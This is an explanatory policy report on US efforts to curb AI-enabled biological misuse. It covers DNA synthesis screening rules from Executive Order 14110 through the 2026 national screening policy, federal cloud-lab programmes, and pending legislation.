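# US policy on AI-enabled biological misuse, DNA synthesis screening and automated laboratories

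## Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 rules on screening DNA orders

United States policy on AI-enabled biological misuse aims to keep AI systems from making biological weapons easier to build. It took shape in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Few of the federal measures apply to AI models directly, and most concern the sale of synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA made to order by machine from a written sequence. These measures rely on synthesis screening, in which the seller checks the customer and the order before filling it.

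Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA. A researcher sends a sequence, written as a string of letters representing nucleotides, to a provider, which is a company or facility that makes synthetic nucleic acids and distributes them to customers. Drug companies, universities and contract research organizations (companies that do laboratory work for clients) place most of the orders. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA on the premises. Some researchers never handle the DNA or RNA because they use a cloud lab, a highly automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by specifying experiments in software.

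Governments treat an order for synthetic DNA as a control point because it is where information turns into material. The genome sequences of many pathogens are public, and software can help someone choose or design a sequence, but a sequence alone cannot infect anyone. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key chokepoint for this reason. Concern about synthesis predates modern AI. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, produced infectious poliovirus from synthetic material, without starting from live virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian*, using an invented company name, ordered a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount both episodes in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. They also report the skeptics' reply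 that obtaining a fragment is only the first step of a complicated process and that hands-on skill remains a barrier.

Federal law already regulates the possession, use and transfer of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, regardless of who funds the work. Laboratories that hold them must register, and their staff undergo federal background checks. The genomes of some select agent viruses are also select agents. The Commerce Control List names agents and genetic sequences that require an export license. A provider that ships a listed sequence to an unauthorized buyer may therefore be liable, but Epstein and colleagues note that neither set of rules requires companies to screen their orders.

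Most other federal biosecurity rules are funding conditions, which bind an organization only because it accepts federal money. A grantee that breaks one may lose its grant or be refused the next. In the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), Todd Kuiken distinguishes these conditions from statutes with legal penalties and from self-governance by laboratories. Kuiken found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent program, and found that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

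### The voluntary guidance of 2010 and 2023

Screening began in the industry. Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. In October 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued voluntary guidance advising sellers of double-stranded DNA to verify their customers and to look for stretches of 200 base pairs that matched a regulated organism more closely than any other.

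Carter and Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute found in 2015 that most companies complied voluntarily. They also noted that federal grantees and contractors bought a large share of the DNA sold in the United States. Requiring these buyers to use companies that screen would therefore give the remaining companies a strong incentive to screen, and the 2024 rules are based on this idea.

By then the 2010 guidance was out of date, because laboratories could convert one kind of nucleic acid into another and build long sequences from very short ones. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended the advice to all DNA and RNA, and covered buyers, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as providers. The new guidance was still voluntary. It recommended that companies examine stretches of 50 nucleotides, down from 200, within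 three years. It appeared on 13 October 2023, so the three years end on 13 October 2026, a date that recurs in the later rules.

### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 seventeen days later. Section 4.4 of the order concerns AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons" (Federal Register, 2023).

Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110 begins by requiring two studies. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how it might help counter them. The resulting report to the President had to identify the types of model that posed a risk and recommend ways to regulate their training, deployment, publication or use. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission the second study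 from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its subjects included generative models trained on biological data and the security implications of pathogen datasets that the government hosts or pays for.

The rest of section 4.4 deals with synthetic nucleic acids, on the reasoning that AI could substantially increase the risk of their misuse. It sets up a sequence of tasks:

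1. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would write a screening framework within 180 days, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking that screening works.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, would work with industry on specifications, on the security of sequence databases and on ways to assess whether a provider conforms.
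3. Within 180 days of the framework's release, every agency that funds life-sciences research would require its grantees to buy only from providers and manufacturers that adhere to it.
4. The Department of Homeland Security would develop stress tests for screening systems and report on the results each year.

The third task gave the framework its force. The second and fourth were supposed to establish whether providers were doing what they promised.

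In section 4.2 of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose AI models with potential military or other dangerous uses. The reports would cover the companies' training plans, the security of their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine what a model does) and the results of safety tests. Until NIST issued testing guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors.

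The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that specialized biology models use far less computing power than large language models, so a single threshold would have missed them. Companies had to report models above these thresholds, but section 4.2 did not bar them from training the models or require them to wait for approval.

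### The 2024 Framework

OSTP published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024 and revised it that September. The framework did not legally bind providers, but it placed obligations on their federally funded customers through the terms of their grants.

The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter to the department's grant officers, required them to add a standard term to new life-sciences awards. Under that term, a recipient may obtain synthetic nucleic acids, and machines that make them, only from companies that attest to implementing the Framework. The recipient must also include the same requirement in any subaward that may involve such purchases.

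In the April text, OSTP (2024) asked six things of providers and, with some differences, of the manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers:

1. Attest to following the Framework, either on a public website or in a statement to both the customer and the funding agency.
2. Screen orders for sequences of concern, the stretches of DNA or RNA that the rules single out because of their link to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
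3. Screen customers. When an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider confirms that both the buyer and the buyer's institution are legitimate, and asks whether the material will go on to a third party. Manufacturers vet everyone who buys a synthesizer.
4. Report potentially illegitimate orders to the authorities, including, where appropriate, the nearest FBI field office.
5. Keep screening records for at least three years, including the reasons for accepting a customer whose order raised a flag.
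6. Protect the data. This covers customers' identities and proprietary information, and also the screening databases, since a compiled list of harmful sequences could itself help someone with bad intentions.

According to OSTP (2024), the September revision required providers to assess the identity of every customer, not only those ordering sequences of concern. It also required the attestation to name a contact, carry the signature of someone with authority to answer for the company and be updated by 1 January each year. In a typical attestation, a letter signed by its chief executive, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience (2024) promised to tell federally funded customers and agencies within 72 hours if its adherence changed.

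#### Sequences of concern and the screening window

The definition of a sequence of concern started from the existing legal lists. A sequence qualified if its "best match," meaning the closest match in a reference database, belonged to a select agent or an agent on the Commerce Control List. It did not qualify if the same sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism or toxin. Providers could apply this test without judging what a gene does, but it was limited to organisms the government had already listed.

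It also caught harmless material, because dangerous bacteria carry many genes that have nothing to do with disease. In September OSTP let providers exempt such sequences. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, a guide to complying with the revised text, the exemption covered genes from non-viral agents whose functions could not reasonably be connected with disease or toxicity. It did not cover sequences from regulated viruses. Epstein and colleagues consider the change a significant break with earlier policy and say it limited the whole Framework to genes known to contribute to harm. The wording in the Johns Hopkins guide supports a narrower reading, in which providers could choose whether to use the exemption.

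The screening window is the length of sequence that a provider compares with the database at one time. It was initially 200 nucleotides. From 13 October 2026 it would fall to 50, so that shorter stretches of a dangerous sequence would trigger a review. OSTP attached further changes to the same date:

- Providers would look for related short pieces across a customer's orders, and not just within a single one.
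- They would make efforts to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity even when these came from unregulated organisms.
- Manufacturers would build screening into benchtop synthesizers, so that the machine checked a sequence before making it.

There were practical reasons for the delay. When HHS sought public comment on its own guidance, respondents broadly favored a shorter window but warned about the cost of investigating false alarms and the lack of an agreed database of harmful sequences. Screening costs were also rising as a share of the price of DNA, because synthesis was getting cheaper while the cost of expert review wasn't falling.

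#### Cloud labs and contract research organizations

The Framework also named several unconventional kinds of provider, including cloud labs, contract research organizations, university core facilities and biofoundries (automated centers for engineering biological systems). It defined a cloud lab as a highly automated research laboratory with a range of analytical and synthesis capabilities that "can be remotely operated by specifying experimental protocols via software."

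The Framework's scope is narrower than that list suggests. It "applies to the distribution by Providers of synthetic nucleic acids," including distribution by cloud labs and contract research organizations that can synthesize nucleic acids themselves. A provider is an entity that synthesizes and distributes nucleic acids as a transactional service. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security concluded in its guide that a cloud lab or contract research organization that does not offer such a service counts as a customer. This distinction matters when an AI agent submits an experiment to a cloud lab and the lab does not ship any DNA.

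### Self-attestation and federal money

The Framework's main weakness was that it relied on providers to vouch for themselves. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), a grantee could meet the condition by checking a provider's website for an attestation. Nobody had to test whether the provider's screening worked. Providers chose their own software, and OSTP told them to apply NIST standards "where available." Epstein and colleagues report that neither NIST's specifications nor Homeland Security's stress tests appeared before the order was revoked, and that no formal method for verifying compliance emerged.

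Companies that promised to screen orders may not all have done so to the same standard. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies for a 2024 study and found that they differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. They attributed this to a lack of standardized oversight. In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested had agreed to supply DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent. The industry consortium, which had twelve members among the 38, called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders came from people affiliated with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened them correctly. The objection has some weight, because an order from a known laboratory is a poor test of how a company screens unknown customers. The study also predates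 the attestations, so it provides no evidence about them. But the dispute shows that outsiders could establish little about a company's screening without an agreed test.

The Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that self-attestation had left dangerous gaps. It wanted third parties to assess screening's performance under pressure rather than compliance on paper. OSTP had written in 2024 that it would explore independent audits. Mehta and Hopkins agree that a mandate without validated ways of measuring performance risks becoming a formality, but they warn that requiring third-party screening too quickly could constrict the market.

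The rules' reliance on federal funding was a second limit on their reach. A company or individual spending private money had no duty to choose an attesting provider, and a provider with no grant-funded customers lost nothing by declining to attest. Even for providers that did attest, the text applied the six duties only to purchases made with federal life-sciences money, though it encouraged broader use. It was unclear how the rules applied to laboratories with both public and private funds. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, advised such laboratories to buy everything from attesting providers for security and simplicity.

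The counterargument is that companies would adopt the standard for commercial reasons. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes most federal money for life-sciences research, and Epstein and colleagues expect that a condition set by NIH alone would bring almost all companies up to its standard. This is a good argument for large providers, which depend on university customers and mostly screened already. It is weaker for the smaller firms that, according to Mehta and Hopkins, still screened inconsistently in 2024, and a malicious buyer would have the most reason to seek out those firms.

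### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (notes to the U.S. Code). In another order that month, he told his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting threshold for biological models, an interim figure that was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined a more permanent one. The order's two studies were one-time tasks, and the deadlines for starting or completing them had passed months before. NIST and Homeland Security no longer had a presidential instruction to finish their standards and stress tests. NIST continued some of the technical work anyway. Later in 2025 it published a comparison of screening tools against a standard set of sequences, as *A perspective and demonstration of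 an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* describes.

The funding condition proved the most durable because agencies had by then written it into their own documents. The Department of Energy letter was to stay in effect until superseded or canceled. *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2025), a contract clause at the department's Brookhaven National Laboratory, has a revision date of 20 February 2025, a month after the revocation. But Mehta and Hopkins write that the loss of the order that had called for the Framework put the Framework's standing in question.

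The grace period for federally funded researchers ended on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues treat that order as rescinding the Framework outright, but ASPR's page on the HHS website, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says only that agencies will revise or replace it. Some academic researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which guidelines applied to them. The deadline passed in August 2025, and no replacement had appeared when Epstein and colleagues published their history in June 2026.

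## The 2025 AI Action Plan: biosecurity measures and support for automated labs

OSTP was still working toward its August 2025 deadline for a new screening framework when the White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July. Trump had called for the plan in the January order that began the review of Biden's AI policies. The plan addresses biology in two sections, one recommending three measures against AI-enabled biological misuse and the other recommending public investment in cloud labs.

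The plan does not bind anyone by itself. The objective given in its introduction is to "articulate policy recommendations," according to *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An agency has to turn a recommendation into a grant condition, a contract or a program before anyone outside government must comply with it.

### Screening, data sharing and tests of AI models

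The plan recommends requiring all institutions that receive federal money for scientific research to use synthesis providers and equipment with "robust" sequence screening and customer verification (AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The government would also create enforcement mechanisms instead of relying on voluntary attestation, the main weakness of the 2024 Framework.

Read literally, the plan covers all DNA purchases by a federally funded institution, whatever the field of research or the budget that pays for them, whereas the Framework's duties applied only to purchases made with federal life-sciences money. Buyers with no federal research funding would remain outside the plan's rule.

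The plan names no agency to carry out this recommendation and sets no deadline. The work fell to OSTP, which Executive Order 14292 had already told to revise or replace the Framework. Melissa Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, notes that the funding condition and the call for enforcement both mirror that order. The plan therefore added political support more than new policy. OSTP issued the replacement, the 2026 Policy, on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline.

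The plan also does not define "robust" screening. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted 63 entries on the select agent list and about 150 once export-controlled items were included. A company that screens only against such lists may miss a new harmful sequence designed by an AI tool. CSIS thought in 2025 that designing a dangerous new organism was still well beyond the best AI systems, but it urged OSTP to plan for screening based on what a sequence does.

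The plan calls for OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for providers to share data and identify customers who may be fraudulent or malicious. Hopkins explains that a provider currently cannot tell how one order relates to orders the same customer has placed elsewhere. Hopkins proposed that NIST designate a third party to collect reports of suspicious orders in a database and analyze them. Providers would not have to run the database, and they would have no direct access to it, so they could not look through their competitors' business. Hopkins expected that Congress would have to pay for it. The plan's recommendation does not oblige providers to share anything, and the plan sets no deadline for creating a system.

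The remaining biosecurity measure concerns AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models for national security risks. Under the plan, it would build and maintain evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions. Under a separate passage, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier AI systems, the most capable models, for risks that include biological weapons.

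There was already evidence that such tests were needed. CSIS cites an April 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since surpassed, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. This result weakens the argument that chatbots cannot provide practical know-how, although a written test cannot show whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in the lab.

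CAISI would do this work "in partnership with frontier AI developers," and its agreements with them are voluntary. Executive Order 14110 had required developers of models above its computing thresholds to report their safety tests. The plan calls for publishing evaluations of political censorship in Chinese models, where appropriate, but not for publishing CAISI's biological evaluations. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to judge how much biological testing CAISI does or how well it does it.

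It is also unclear which models CAISI should test. Hopkins argues that general language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some specialized biology models could also increase the harm a weapon might do. The largest biology model when Hopkins wrote, Evo 2, took 2.25 × 10^24 computational operations to train, well above the revoked order's reporting threshold for biological models but far below its general one. A test program that selected "frontier" systems by size alone would therefore miss it. Hopkins wanted CAISI to offer evaluations for the few biology models that merit them and to concentrate on pandemic-scale risks, because dozens of broader tests would be costly and could draw attention to lesser dangers.

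CSIS likewise wanted CAISI to test biological design tools, including noncommercial ones. It called the plan's biosecurity measures a promising start, though "largely high-level," and warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened NIST and CAISI.

### The case for public cloud labs

In its section on AI-enabled science, the plan recommends that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy, NIST and other agencies "invest in automated cloud-enabled labs" for fields including chemistry, materials science, neuroscience and biology. Companies, agencies or research institutions could build the labs. The stated reason is that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run experiments on a larger scale.

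In AGORA's copy of the plan, this recommendation has no biosecurity condition. The plan's screening requirement would apply to a lab whose operator receives federal research money, but it covers only where the lab gets its synthetic DNA and RNA. The plan does not cover who may run experiments in these labs, or whether AI systems may.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study how biotechnology affects national security, had made a similar recommendation in April 2025, that Congress authorize NSF to create a network of cloud labs to make it easier for researchers to generate data, according to Michele Hujber. A later NSCEB summary, *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act*, gives the reasons. AI models for biology need large amounts of high-quality data, which automated labs can produce. Few institutions can afford to build such a lab,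 so a shared network would let scientists at rural universities use the same instruments as those at wealthier ones. The commission also argues that China is aggressively collecting biological data for its own models and that the United States has to compete.

The capacity to generate data also worries Hopkins. Someone could program an automated lab to run thousands of experiments, and some of the resulting data, for instance on how a pathogen spreads or escapes immunity, could increase the risk of a pandemic. Hopkins recommended that CAISI identify such datasets and that the government make managed access to them a condition of federal funding. The Action Plan would instead require federally funded researchers to disclose the datasets that AI models use in their research, except for proprietary and sensitive data. The plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and the protection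 this exception offers depends on that decision.

Public funding could help with the problem because an agency that pays for a lab can set conditions on its use, leverage it lacks over privately funded labs. How much this helps depends on the conditions the agency sets.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump went further on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order gives the Secretary of Energy specific tasks with deadlines, subject to available funding. The main one is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would combine federal supercomputers and scientific datasets with tools for autonomous experimentation.

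The platform would also include AI agents, which plan and take a series of actions through software, such as submitting experiments to a laboratory. Under the order, these agents would "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows." The Secretary had until 22 July 2026 to review which federal research facilities have robotic labs capable of AI-directed experiments and what technical and operating standards such work needs. A month later, the Secretary was to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific challenge.

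Biotechnology is one of the order's priority fields, yet the order has no provision on biosecurity or synthesis screening. Its security measures concern classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity and export controls. The Secretary must establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators" of the platform, but the order sets no rule on which experiments a vetted researcher's AI agent may start unsupervised.

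More than 15 federal agencies have since listed problems for the mission to work on in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*. One challenge, on autonomous laboratories, links the mission to NSF's program.

### NSF's programmable cloud laboratories

A week before the Action Plan came out, NSF's *Test Bed* (2025) invited proposals, offering about $100 million for four to six "nodes," existing facilities that would open their instruments to remote users. NSF expanded the program in July 2026, announcing $380 million over four years for 20 teams. The Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million. Some of the nodes work in biology, biotechnology and biochemistry, and others in fields such as metals and electronics. Boston University (2026), one of the winners, received $20 million for automated labs that will run experiments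 for researchers across the country.

NSF's call contains more detailed safeguards than either the Action Plan or the Genesis order:

- Nodes must take measures to prevent inappropriate use, including protocols for secure access and for monitoring what users do.
- Applicants had to describe how they would vet users and experiments, and what access controls they would have.
- Nodes must follow federal policies on dual-use research of concern (work that someone could readily misuse to cause harm) and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.
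- Automated workflows must produce detailed reports that an auditor can check.

NSF also asked applicants in every field to explain how they would balance innovation with safety and security, but it left most of the specifics to them. The call sets no minimum identity check and does not require a person to approve each experiment. It suggests DNA synthesis as one capability for a biotechnology node but does not mention synthesis screening. Any screening requirement would have to come from NSF's general award terms or from government-wide policy.

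The call encourages "self-driving" experiments, in which an AI system uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. It treats AI as part of the laboratory's equipment and users as people. It has no separate rules for an AI agent that belongs to an outside user and submits its own experiments, although such an agent is not clearly either equipment or a user.

NSF expects nodes to share data with one another from the start, and Astera will work with selected teams on publishing data and results quickly. Apart from the dual-use policies, neither the call nor the award announcement includes a rule for holding back data that could increase pandemic risk, which was Hopkins's concern.

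NSF still has time to add detail, because nodes have up to two years to prepare for users from outside the original projects. NSF expects them to bring in most new users in the third and fourth years. On that schedule, wide outside use would begin around 2028.

### The two bills

Two bills would give public cloud labs a basis in law. Senators Todd Young and Andy Kim introduced the *Cloud LAB Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 2676, on 1 August 2025. Representatives Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version, H.R. 7801. Senators John Fetterman and Ted Budd introduced the *National Programmable Cloud Laboratories Network Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 3468, in December 2025. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks to Create Network of Programmable Cloud Labs* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the summary of S. 3468 presents the bill as support for the AI Action Plan.

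| | Cloud LAB Act | Network Act |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | NSF funds at least two within two years of enactment and at least three more within four | NSF designates up to six within one year |
| Biosecurity | NSF must plan for biosecurity from the start of each lab's development; an advisory board recommends safeguards against misuse | No mention; NSF weighs applicants' protocols for "research security, cybersecurity, and responsible access" |
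| User access | NSF decides how users apply, with little or no charge for nonproprietary work | Applicants propose their own protocols |
| AI | Labs generate data to train AI models | NIST sets technical requirements and operating procedures for AI-assisted workflows |
| Expiry | 12 years after enactment | 30 September 2031 |

The Cloud LAB Act addresses biosecurity more fully, and its advisory board must include biosecurity specialists. But it requires only planning and advice, and lets NSF decide whether any lab must screen orders or check its users.

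Neither bill mentions AI agents. The Cloud LAB Act defines a cloud laboratory as one that "scientists" program and control remotely, and an "authorized researcher" as an individual, so it was probably written with human users in mind. But the authorization covers access to the labs' data, not who may operate the instruments. The Network Act's definition doesn't specify who or what controls the lab. NIST could perhaps write rules for agents under its power to set operating procedures, though the bill directs that power toward remote experimentation and reproducibility.

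NSF's 20 awards already exceed the number of labs in either bill. The Cloud LAB Act would still add the advisory board and grants of at least six or eight years. The Network Act would require NSF to survey automated labs outside its network, including private ones, and to record their cybersecurity and research security measures where practicable. NSF's current program has no comparable survey, and the results of the Network Act's survey could help Congress decide whether private labs need their own rules.

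The Senate referred S. 2676 to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse if they are not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

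## The 2026 screening policy and the bills to cover private buyers

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. The order gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the 2024 Framework. The new version was to encourage providers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, quoted that wording with approval in its advice to OSTP. Executive Order 14110 had used the same three adjectives in 2023, but the Framework that followed still relied on self-attestation.

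OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The office asked for a written answer by 17 July.

In the meantime, providers and grantees had several partly overlapping rules and guidance documents to follow. Select agent rules and export controls applied throughout, and HHS's voluntary 2023 guidance remained in place. Under that guidance, as described on ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page, buyers, providers and resellers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of each transfer. Grantees whose awards already contained the 2024 purchasing term had good reason to keep following it, since an award term does not lapse just because the White House plans to rewrite the underlying policy.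 The Framework's move to a 50-nucleotide screening window was also planned for this period, on 13 October 2026, about three weeks before the replacement appeared.

### What the 2026 Policy requires

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Like the Framework, it works through buyers. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through a subaward, must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers." Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, write in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the new policy has verification and penalties behind it. Once it is in full force, a covered order will go through these steps:

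1. The buyer chooses a supplier from a public list. HHS maintains the list in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.
2. The supplier verifies the customer.
3. If the order is 50 nucleotides or longer, the supplier submits it to a "Screener," the policy's term for whoever runs the sequence check. NIST must have verified the Screener.
4. If the order raises a flag, the Screener reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.
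5. The supplier keeps the screening records, including its dealings with the customer, for at least eight years. The Framework's minimum was three.

Providers, manufacturers and resellers can meet these requirements individually or jointly, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. A reseller could presumably rely on the manufacturer's screening.

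Most of the change from 2024 is in NIST's role. NIST will now write the screening standards, test Screeners against them, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also "red-team" Screeners and suppliers, probing them with test cases to see whether they catch what they should. A common list and a common test should narrow the differences in screening that Kane and Parker found among companies in 2024. But an omission from NIST's list would affect every Screener.

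In CITI Program's account of the 2026 Policy, 50 nucleotides is the minimum length of an order that needs screening, whereas in the Framework it was the length of the screening window.

The new policy tightens the rules for benchtop synthesizers. A machine must not run a job unless a verified Screener has authorized it. NTI notes that limited offline use remains possible under conditions that NIST verifies.

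The policy's penalties apply to grantees, who can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that falsely certified compliance could therefore face a fraud suit, in which the government can recover three times its losses. For a supplier, the obvious sanction is removal from the list, and it would then lose every customer with federal life-sciences money.

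The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. The 2026 Policy has already replaced the Framework, but it will replace the relevant parts of HHS's guidance only once it is fully implemented. Until the new requirements start, that voluntary guidance is again the main government-wide screening standard.

The Framework named cloud labs and contract research organizations among the providers it covered. NTI and CITI Program describe the new duties in terms of providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors. It is unclear from those broader categories how the policy treats a laboratory that makes DNA for its own experiments.

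### Gaps in the policy and its burden on institutions

Biosecurity specialists broadly welcomed the change. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, includes reactions from three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the shift from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary, but only one measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

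The critics' main complaints all concern the policy's reach or resources. Esvelt and NTI both point out that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The text says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but Severance and Jordan found no mechanism for achieving this. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, though it has no duty to. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

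Esvelt hopes that suppliers will extend screening to all their customers anyway. That seems likely for companies that already run a verified system, since sorting orders by funding source would be extra work. It is much less likely for companies with no federally funded business, which the policy gives no new reason to change. Esvelt also finds some key wording vague and worries that the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves room for abuse when a customer uses several suppliers.

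The equipment rules also leave a gap because, as Gronvall notes, they apply only to new benchtop synthesizers, and many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them to. How much this gap matters depends on how long the older machines last and what they can make.

NIST's budget may be the most immediate problem, because suppliers cannot use a verified Screener until NIST has written the standards and completed the verification. Endy said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and that the money for it is uncertain. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding." The concern has a precedent, since NIST had not issued the specifications for the 2024 Framework when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. If NIST falls behind, agencies will have to delay the purchasing rule or accept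 suppliers whose screening nobody has tested.

The opposite worry is that research institutions will carry heavy duties for little added protection. Esvelt expects the policy to create a large workload for biosafety officers. University laboratories buy mostly from large companies, most of which already screened orders, and an attacker would avoid ordering through a federal grant. On this view, the government is threatening a whole university with a five-year loss of funding to police the purchases least likely to cause harm.

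The threat is real, but much of the daily work should fall on suppliers and Screeners. The institution has to make sure its laboratories buy from the list, which will be harder where individual researchers place their own orders. The rule is meant mainly to change how suppliers behave, so it looks more worthwhile for institutions if suppliers go on to screen all their customers.

In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Hovde, Weathers and Franz, policy analysts at Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Enterprise Institute, cite a British analysis that put the security benefit of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. They expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Any such ratio depends heavily on estimates of how likely a rare catastrophe is and how much screening reduces that likelihood. The British figure is a reason to think that screening is worth paying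 for in general, but it does not measure the burden that the 2026 Policy places on universities.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research

Gronvall also warned that many ways to alter a pathogen's DNA do not begin with an order for synthetic DNA. Rules on the research itself are relevant to these methods. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-sciences research, including dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous.

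In *The Wall Street Journal*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave three principles behind the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The first is that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work and foreign research without proper oversight. The second is that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks. The third is that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk work.

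The policy does not cover most purely computational work unless it is followed by a plan to make the agent. A researcher who uses an AI model to predict which mutations would help a virus spread would therefore usually fall outside the policy until the project includes building the virus.

There is a good case for that limit, because a rule covering all modeling of pathogens would include a great deal of ordinary vaccine and drug research. Its weakness is that one person can design something and another can build it. The designer may not plan to make anything, and the research policy may not cover the person who later uses the design. The main safeguard is then screening of the DNA order, which works only if the supplier does it and the list of sequences of concern covers the design.

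The policy also sets up a group to monitor AI in biology. The group could warn the government earlier if the line between design and construction is in the wrong place, but monitoring alone does not restrict any model or experiment.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress would have to pass a law to extend a screening duty to the whole market. Two pending bills would regulate sales of synthetic nucleic acids, and a third would fund research on standards.

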